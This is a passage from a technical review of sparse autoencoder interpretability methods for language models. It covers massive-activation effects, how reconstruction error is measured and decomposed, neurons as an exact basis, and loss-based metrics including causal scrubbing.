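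On GPT-2, the penalty raised the sharing rate of the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the FVU outside PC1 stayed near 13.9 percent. SAEs trained with the older objective, which penalizes strengths from the start, had sharing rates of 95 to 100 percent in all eight models tested.

The penalty raised the number of partly aligned features from 65 to about 1,300, most of which now recurred, rather than replacing the tiles with one aligned feature as the two-feature example would suggest. Its effect also depends on the training setup. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs that limited the size of each gradient, a penalty of the same nominal strength left the autoencoders with almost no active features, and they explained no variance outside PC1.

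### The PC1 bypass

Delisle and Tan use a more direct repair, which they call a bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back before passing the result to the language model. For an existing SAE, they suggest the simpler correction of excluding features with any substantial PC1 alignment from the importance ranking.

| Share of features that recur in another run | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features left out | Top 50, bypass |
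|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The bypass also improves reconstruction, because an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 when reconstructing a massive activation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the FVU outside PC1 fell from 33.0 to 21.8 percent, a reduction of about a third, while total explained variance rose only from 99.96 to 99.98 percent. In the other eight models, the FVU outside PC1 fell by 0.8 to 4.9 percent of its earlier value.

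Storing PC1 separately adds one number per token, so the researchers also tested a bypass with 63 features instead of 64. It kept 99.4 percent of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80 percent in three other models, so the larger budget does not explain all of the benefit.

About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from the 1.9 percent of tokens with very large activations, so even the FVU outside PC1 partly measures how well an SAE handles these tokens. On the remaining tokens, the ordinary Qwen SAE left 27.8 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 32.3 percent on all tokens in the same test.

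The corrected rankings also picked out more useful features. In one test, the researchers tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by copying the strengths of five features from another sentence. Neither features from the original top 50 nor randomly chosen features ever succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When the researchers left out the aligned features, the success rates rose to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent respectively, though two of the three are still low.

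### Where the effect is weak and what remains open

The two Gemma models have the smallest PC1 shares in the study, and their most important features were already highly reproducible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur almost only at the first token, and the top features recurred more often than in the worst-affected models. Depth also matters, since at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top 50 features recurred without a bypass.

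Many publicly released SAEs avoid most of the problem through preprocessing. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the FVU outside PC1 was typically 2 to 5 percent higher than the total FVU, but in Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it. When Delisle and Tan measured one of these SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total for the rescaled activations and 10.9 times the total for the original ones.

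The proof that PC1 has no unique decomposition covers only an isolated signal along one direction, while a real SAE also has to reconstruct everything else. In 40 attempts across eight models, the researchers reset only the PC1-related features to random values and retrained them. None came within 1 percent of the original's reconstruction error. Exact ties between decompositions may therefore be rare once the rest of the dictionary is fixed, even though complete training runs reach nearly equal scores.

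The bypass doesn't make the dictionary as a whole reproducible. With it, between 44 and 68 percent of all features recurred, about the same as without it. In DINOv2, an image model, the bypass lowered the sharing rate of the whole dictionary from 28.8 to 16.6 percent. Automated descriptions of the top features became more accurate in the worst-affected language models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

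### What one variance figure can support

We can use variance explained to compare the size of the errors of two SAEs for the same model and layer, provided that we compute both scores with the same formula, centering and tokens, and that both SAEs use the same number of active features.

Without centering (subtracting the mean), the denominator includes the mean's squared length as variance to be explained, even though an SAE can reproduce the mean with a constant. Forgetting this step barely affected Heimersheim's results, but it could matter more where the mean is large. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean points in nearly the same direction as the first principal component, so leaving it in would give that direction even more weight.

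The choice of token positions can have a much larger effect. Dropping the first token of each passage lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2, but only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Passage length also matters, because first tokens make up a larger share of the tokens in shorter passages. One released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6 percent of the variance on passages of 128 tokens and 88.1 percent on passages of 2,049. With PC1 excluded, the score rose slightly, from 80.6 percent on the shorter passages to 82.2 percent on the longer ones. Discarding early positions, as Engels and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

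In GPT-2 SAEs with the same dictionary size, the FVU outside PC1 was 18.3 percent with 32 active features, 14.9 percent with 64 and 11.3 percent with 128. SAEBench's documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore recommends comparing methods over a range of sparsities.

Even with all of this fixed, comparing SAEs by the total can lead to choosing the wrong one. Delisle and Tan also trained Qwen SAEs on whitened activations, rescaled so that directions with little variance counted for more. This lowered the error outside PC1 by 39 percent but made the total error 2.4 times as large. A researcher who looked only at the total would have rejected the whitened SAEs, despite their much lower error outside PC1. Reporting PC1's share and the error outside it alongside the total would prevent this.

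Lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee more useful features. *SAEBench* found that gains on standard measures such as reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, scored slightly worse on those measures but was much better at separating concepts. Practical tests have faults too, and Chanin found two of SAEBench's metrics too unreliable to use.

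The unexplained share also does not determine how much the error affects the model's predictions. This share was less than a tenth as large for the Qwen SAEs as for the GPT-2 SAEs, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the loss more in Qwen (by 0.115) than in GPT-2 (by 0.081).

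## What the reconstruction error contains

An SAE can fail to reconstruct an activation for several reasons. Its dictionary may lack some of the features the model uses. The activation may contain something that no short list of features can express, such as noise. Or the SAE may have the right features but give them the wrong strengths. A larger dictionary can supply missing features but may not reduce the rest of the error, so how much it helps depends on how large each part is.

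Engels and colleagues write these possibilities as an equation. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, with only a few active at once, plus a dense part spread over many directions. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{y}_i$ and strength $w_i$, and the SAE has learned approximate versions of the $m$ most common features, then

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i\mathbf{y}_i-\hat w_i\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

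Introduced error is the part of the reconstruction error that the SAE itself creates. The researchers could not measure the parts of the error directly because a language model's true features are unknown, so they tested how much of the error they could predict from the activation.

### Linear and nonlinear error

They studied 329 publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they used 150,000 activations to find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ as $B\mathbf{x}$, then scored $B$ on 97,000 other activations. The linear error is $B\mathbf{x}$, and the nonlinear error is the rest.

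R squared ranged from 15 to 72 percent and was lower for SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active features. It would be about zero if the errors were unrelated to the activations.

Missing features would make the error linearly predictable from the activation. Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular features and the SAE represents only two. The error is then the third feature times its strength, and multiplying the activation by a matrix that keeps the third direction and deletes the other two reproduces it exactly. Mistakes in the strengths are harder to predict with a matrix because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

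The linear part of the error doesn't correspond exactly to the missing features. If a model has more features than dimensions, as most SAE research assumes, the features can't all be perpendicular. No matrix can then isolate every missing feature, and some of them will end up in the nonlinear error. Conversely, an SAE that made every feature strength 10 percent too small would leave a perfectly linear error of $0.1\mathbf{x}$, even though no feature is missing.

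The reconstructions from Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs for the Gemma models, are about 10 percent too short. If $B$ only corrected this shortening, its output would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the whole explanation. However, an SAE that shrank some features more than others could also produce a value below 1.

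The researchers tested their interpretation on artificial data. They treated one SAE's reconstructions as if they were the model's activations, so that they knew every feature, and then hid some of the features and added noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But when they built activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. The split is therefore trustworthy only if a model's missing features are arranged much like those SAEs have already found.

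The two kinds of error were also fairly similar. The researchers trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the linear error and 59 percent of the nonlinear error unexplained, and automated descriptions of their features were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error found enough structure to explain 41 percent of it, which would be surprising if that error were mostly noise.

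### Larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

The size of the error is easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length.

Sparse features can explain this as well. Suppose that two perpendicular features have strengths of 3 and 2 whenever they are active. The squared length is 9 when only the first is active and 13 when both are. The linear function $(3\mathbf{y}_1 + 2\mathbf{y}_2)\cdot\mathbf{x}$ gives exactly these values. If the strengths vary, the prediction gets worse. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the correlation is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.90, which corresponds to an R squared of 82 percent. (The paper gives a correlation of 0.73, which appears to be an arithmetic mistake.)

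The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which the researchers take as evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. But part of the difference follows from the definitions. Multiplying a sparse sum of features by a matrix gives another sparse sum, so the squared length of the linear error would tend to be easy to predict whatever the error's cause.

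Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. They could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's by a single constant, though less well when the two sizes were far apart. Making an SAE larger therefore seems to reduce error by a similar proportion on most tokens, leaving the same tokens with the largest errors. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same on each token.

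In most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the size of the reconstruction error much better than the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active features or the model's loss did. The exceptions were the first few layers, where the token's identity was the best predictor.

### Why a floor would matter

Suppose an SAE leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained, and we repeatedly quadruple the size of its dictionary. If each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, the unexplained share falls to 16, 12.8 and then 10.2 percent, and eventually approaches zero. But if each step instead halves the distance to a floor of 12 percent, the share falls to 16, 14 and then 13 percent, and no dictionary of any size explains more than 88 percent of the variance.

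Engels and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues (2024) found that reconstruction error falls toward a floor as the dictionary grows, and suggested that the floor might come from dense structure in the activations. Engels and colleagues add a measure called nonlinear FVU, which is the share of variance that the SAE and a linear correction, $B\mathbf{x}$, together leave unexplained. If the correction explains 50 percent of the variance in the error, an SAE with a total FVU of 20 percent has a nonlinear FVU of about 10 percent.

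In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across dictionary sizes for a fixed number of active features. The total FVU fell as dictionaries grew, but so did the predictable fraction of the error (R squared). For example, if the total falls from 20 to 15 percent while R squared falls from 50 to 33 percent, the nonlinear FVU stays at about 10 percent. When the researchers extrapolated both curves to larger dictionaries, the total leveled off above the nonlinear FVU. They interpret this to mean that very wide SAEs would learn nearly all the missing features, but the dense part and the introduced error would remain.

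There are several reasons not to trust this extrapolation very far. In the other layers the researchers examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although they had few SAEs to compare there. It also fell when more features could be active at once, so the floor applies only to a given level of sparsity. Finally, curves with and without a floor can look alike over a limited range. For example, the two sequences above start with the same two values and differ by less than three points after three quadruplings.

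Missing features probably remain a problem even in very large dictionaries. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could name every London borough, but the SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of widening, predicting that larger dictionaries keep the common features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. The predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. This supports the assumption by Engels and colleagues that SAEs learn the most common features first. The two results are compatible because a dictionary can keep gaining real features while its total error approaches a floor.

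### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". Gurnee replaced a model's activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did. This suggested that SAEs were damaging something the model relies on, and that their reconstruction scores understated the damage.

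But random directions are a weak comparison. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random direction has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any particular direction that matters to the model. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, and later layers are more likely to respond to changes along those.

Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a more realistic comparison, in which they moved each activation toward another real one. Lee (2024) pointed out that this subtracts part of the original activation, so it also weakens whatever the original represented. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used random directions that resemble differences between activations but don't involve the original. Against this baseline, SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect.

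Current evidence suggests that SAE errors do about as much harm as other realistic changes of the same size. The errors are still harmful, but they are no longer evidence of a special defect in SAEs.

Engels and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately by adding one or the other back to the reconstruction before passing it to the rest of the model. Each lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps helped slightly more, so it would be a mistake to ignore the nonlinear error as noise. The test can't identify where the harm comes from, because adding the nonlinear error back could either restore features that the SAE missed or cancel damage that the SAE did. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE features face the same ambiguity, because they often keep the errors as separate components, called error nodes, that nobody can interpret.

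### Ways to shrink the residual

An SAE's encoder chooses features and their strengths in one step, which may not give the best reconstruction its dictionary allows. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of several Gemma SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower search that adds features one at a time and readjusts their strengths. The number of active features stayed the same. They also tried to predict the error at one layer from the outputs of SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model.

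| Change | Total error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary, equally many active features | Falls | About constant in middle layers |
| More active features | Falls | Falls |
| Gradient pursuit instead of the encoder | FVU falls by 3–5% | Almost unchanged |
| Predictions from earlier SAEs | Explain 6–10% of it | Explain 4–14% of it |

The gradient pursuit result weakens the case that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error. If poor encoding caused most of that error, better encoding should have reduced it. Gradient pursuit is an imperfect search, so the encoder may still cause some of the error, but the dictionary and the limit on active features now seem more likely causes.

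The results for earlier SAEs show that a small part of the error was available in readable form elsewhere in the model. The SAE's own output predicted far more of the nonlinear error, about 50 percent, but the two are related by construction because the nonlinear error is what remains after subtracting that output.

Another option is to train the SAE on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same sizes. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every sparsity. Their errors were also less linearly predictable, as we would expect if the general SAEs had lacked medical features. The paper reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, which implies that the whole improvement came from a reduction in linear error. The medical SAEs are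 also less general, since a dictionary of medical features does little to explain how the model writes code.

Engels and colleagues suggest storing dense directions separately instead of reconstructing them from sparse features. The PC1 bypass does this for a single direction.

### Neurons as an exact alternative

Neurons avoid reconstruction error altogether. Each neuron in an MLP block computes one number, its activation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, the neuron then adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Writing $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ for its vector, the block's output is

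$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_j,$$

plus a constant in some models. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but the vectors come from the model itself, so nothing is left over. The formula covers only the MLP blocks. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and their contributions need a separate explanation.

Researchers turned away from neurons because many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reconsiders these objections by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both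 cases, the neuron promotes the word "John" (the program is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. They are also percentages of neuron poles,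 so they can't be read as shares of the model's behavior.

The obvious drawback of using neurons is that a large model has too many to read. In practice people have to drop the weak ones, which again leaves a residual. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

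A research group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9 percent limit to compare 23 models. Within each family of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller fraction of their neurons but a greater number of them:

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
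| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer per token. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained used 64 features, although their errors were not limited in the same way. The group also found that the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent, though ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12 percent.

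These counts are for preserving the model's predictions on text in general. Explaining a single behavior can take far fewer parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for explaining single behaviors. If that holds widely, SAEs don't make up for their reconstruction error by giving shorter explanations, at least when someone is tracing a particular circuit.

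Although the sum over neurons is exact, readers need a description of what each neuron does, and those descriptions are approximate. Tigges and colleagues had a language model simulate neurons' activations from short written descriptions, then replaced the real values with the simulated ones. For strong activations, this reversed 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a test could reverse.

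## Measuring explained behavior by the change in loss

To test how much an approximation's errors change a model's predictions, researchers replace the model's activations with the approximation's output, run the later layers as usual, and compare the resulting loss with the original loss. Several of the SAE experiments use this method.

### Splicing and loss recovered

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2 and splicing in an SAE raises it to 3. (These losses are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.) The typical probability of the correct token, averaged geometrically, then falls from 13.5 to 5.0 percent. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers compare it with the damage from destroying the layer's information completely, usually by setting its activations to zero. Loss recovered is one minus the ratio of the two increases:

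$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses the second form, with zero ablation as the baseline. If zero ablation raises the loss to 13, the SAE in the example scores 10/11, or 90.9 percent. If a less disruptive baseline, such as the mean activation, raises it only to 7, the same SAE scores 4/5, or 80 percent.

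A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss of 13 does worse than uniform guessing and must assign high probability to wrong tokens much of the time. The baseline also depends on where the SAE is placed. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, while zeroing one MLP block's output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

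In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected that zero ablation of the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor explanation can get a high score. Their own 16-million-feature SAE, which reconstructed GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by this measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much compute.

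### Converting the damage into training compute

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that the second figure is more informative. Loss gets harder to reduce as models improve, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0. Loss recovered is the same for both if the baseline increase is the same. Readers also can't convert it into another measure unless the paper reports the original loss and the baseline, and Bushnaq found that some papers don't.

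The conversion uses a scaling curve, which predicts the loss of a well-trained model from its training compute. As an invented example, let $r$ be compute as a fraction of what the original model used, and let

$$L(r) = 1.5 + 0.5\,r^{-0.15}.$$

The original model, at $r = 1$, has a loss of 2. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.5. Solving for $r$ gives the compute that matches any spliced loss:

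| Loss after splicing | Loss recovered (baseline 13) | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 53% |
| 2.2 | 98.2% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.07% |

A spliced loss of 2.2 gives nearly the same two scores as the GPT-4 SAE, so an SAE can recover 98 percent of the loss even though the spliced model only matches a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Bushnaq estimated that most SAEs would keep 1 to 10 percent of the original compute, or less, and knew of no better result than the 10 percent for GPT-4. These estimates are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a circuit through SAE features requires SAEs at several layers, which could raise the loss further.

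That GPT-4 figure dates from 2024, and the conversion hasn't become standard. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports both loss recovered and the raw increase in loss, and Delisle and Tan report the raw increase.

In the replies to Bushnaq, one researcher agreed that zero ablation gives misleadingly large numbers. Another agreed in principle but pointed out that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, and the answer depends heavily on the curve. If the lowest possible loss in the example were 1.0 instead of 1.5, with the same exponent and original loss, a spliced loss of 2.2 would correspond to 30 percent of the compute instead of 11 percent. The second researcher preferred to report the raw increase, and suggested that SAEs could be useful even if they lose a lot of effective compute, so people should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

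Another participant argued that a large model might lose most of its circuits and still predict common tokens correctly, so the same raw increase in loss could reflect far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Effective compute partly corrects for this, but it only measures how well the spliced model predicts text. It doesn't measure how closely that model resembles the original, since two models with the same loss can make different mistakes.

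### When activation error and loss disagree

Reconstruction error and loss usually improve together. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of an SAE's dictionary, the increase in loss followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* describes a fine-tuning method that lowered the reconstruction error of 47 of 51 existing SAEs for Pythia-160M. Across reconstruction error, loss increase and loss recovered, the fine-tuned versions did better in 116 of 153 comparisons, the same in 26 and worse in 11.

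The relationship between reconstruction error and loss depends on the type of SAE. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs raised GPT-2's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did at the same reconstruction error. Comparing only reconstruction errors would therefore understate TopK's advantage.

Total FVU and the increase in loss also rank models differently. Of Delisle and Tan's nine models, the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs have the lowest total FVU but only the sixth-smallest increase in loss, 0.115 nats. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the highest total FVU but the smallest increase, 0.080 nats. Part of this reversal comes from Qwen's massive activations, since the PC1 bypass reduced Qwen's increase in loss by 44 percent. The comparison is rough because a nat of loss may not mean the same thing in each model.

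*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a February 2026 research log, reports a similar reversal between two sizes of the same model family. With eight active features at a middle layer, an SAE explained 80.7 percent of the variance in Pythia-70M and 96.1 percent in Pythia-410M. Yet splicing in its reconstruction raised the loss by 66 percent in the smaller model and 76.5 percent in the larger one. The squared error per token was 3.7 times as large in the larger model, but the variance was 18 times as large, so the SAE explained a larger share of it.

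The pattern held in the same direction at all six sparsity levels tested, though the uncertainty ranges for the two loss figures overlap at eight features. Some of it probably comes from undertraining, since each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active features and 100 million tokens, splicing raised the loss by 10.2 percent in the smaller model and 8.0 percent in the larger one, which reverses the order. The log's explanation of R squared still holds after this correction, but its evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct mostly does not.

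Disagreements also appear within a single model. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks, measuring errors in predicting how several features jointly affect the model's behavior. Across 1,800 cases per task, an SAE's FVU on a prompt had rank correlations of only −0.11 to 0.03 with these errors. A measure of how badly the effects of single features add up correlated more strongly, at 0.20 to 0.43. These correlations pool individual prompts, so a large difference in average FVU between SAEs could still matter.

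Chanin's results on the SAEBench suite are consistent with that possibility. The suite's metrics ranked SAEs from very different architectures in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among variants of the Matryoshka SAE, the average was 0.08, which is close to no correlation. Reconstruction error seems adequate for rejecting a bad SAE, but choosing between two good ones requires a direct test of the behavior that matters.

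### Causal scrubbing

An SAE provides replacement activations, so researchers can splice it into the model. Many other explanations are claims about what a component does, for example that an attention head checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced a general way to measure the loss under such a claim.

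If a claim is correct, many activations are interchangeable. In one of the post's examples, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another component, C, don't matter. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's output on one input should work equally well on the other. C's output could come from any input.

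Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, at once:

1. Pick a reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, randomly choose another input on which the hypothesis assigns that component the same value.
3. Take everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant from a random input.
4. Repeat the procedure for the components that feed into each important one, until it reaches the inputs.
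5. Run the model with these mixed activations and compute the loss for the reference input's correct answer.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so the test is harder to pass. For the most detailed hypothesis in the post, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

*Causal scrubbing* reports a percentage of loss recovered, using the same formula as for splicing but a different baseline. The baseline is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, so each output is typical of the model but unrelated to the correct answer. According to the appendix, this loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made without any information. The paper presents the percentage as an aid for comparing losses, and the appendix warns that it can be negative or exceed 100 and is "not very meaningful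 as a fraction".

A score can exceed 100 percent because scrubbing can remove noise. If the sum of two correlated quantities disturbs the model's answer, taking them from separate inputs makes the sum vary less, and the scrubbed model may perform better than the original.

The percentage was useful for comparing explanations. The researchers studied induction, the tendency to continue "A B … A" with "B", in a two-layer language model. The standard account says that one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the mark to find what followed the earlier "A". This account recovered only 35 percent of the loss. When the researchers allowed the later head to match three consecutive tokens and added several other routes for information, the score rose to 86 percent. The first account therefore left out something that affects the model's loss. But the revisions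 also let more information through, which made the explanation longer.

### A scrubbed model that did worse than a constant guess

Redwood Research also tested the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Their first claim was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The second and third claims specify how those heads perform these checks.

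In the test data, 26 percent of the strings were balanced. Someone who ignored the string and always gave a 26 percent probability of balance would have a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

| Case | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| First and second claims | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
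| First and third claims | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full explanation recovered 72 percent of the loss, but a constant guess would have recovered 87 percent. The researchers later pointed this out and said they should probably have included the comparison in their table.

They still considered the explanation meaningful. The original model is extremely confident, and scrubbing preserves that confidence, so each mistake produces a large loss. If the loss on correct answers is close to zero, the scrubbed model's errors must each have a loss of about 6.8 nats, meaning the model gives the true answer a probability of roughly 0.1 percent. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

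The reported accuracy supports this defense. Keeping the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers but giving each one a confidence of 82 percent would give a loss of 0.47, compared with 0.573 for the constant guess. The explanation therefore captures information about which strings are balanced. One critic replied that people have no reason to care about results worse than a constant guess unless they come with a very thorough justification. That seems right as a rule for reporting, even though the justification works in this case. A reader who sees "72 percent" alone would probably assume that the explanation does better than a constant guess on the same scale.

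The episode changed how some of the authors interpreted their scores. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, another author, still called the metric by far the most reasonable one proposed. But he now doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and he recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks instead.

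### Rare failures and errors that cancel

Loss recovered is an average over tokens, so it gives very little weight to rare behavior. Suppose an explanation matches a model perfectly except on one token in a million, where it adds 10 nats of loss. The probability of the correct token then falls by a factor of about 22,000, for example from 90 percent to 0.004 percent. But the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, so on a scale of 11 nats the explanation scores 99.99991 percent.

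Most tests wouldn't find such a failure. Delisle and Tan measured the increase in loss on about 18,000 predictions per model, which is plenty for estimating an average, but a sample of that size has less than a 2 percent chance of containing a one-in-a-million token. To find rare failures, testers have to choose inputs on which they are likely, so they need some idea of what the failures are.

Large errors can also cancel. An explanation that raises the loss by 1 nat on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 nat on the other half recovers 100 percent of the loss, although it gets every input wrong. In a discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one participant suggested using the highest loss from several scrubbing experiments instead of the average, which prevents such cancellation. Another worried that the maximum would be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis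 is.

Comparing the two models' outputs on each input also prevents cancellation. Redwood Research did not require this because, if noise causes some of a model's behavior, an explanation would have to reproduce the noise to match every output. That strictness may be worthwhile for a monitoring tool, which has to find unexplained deviations.

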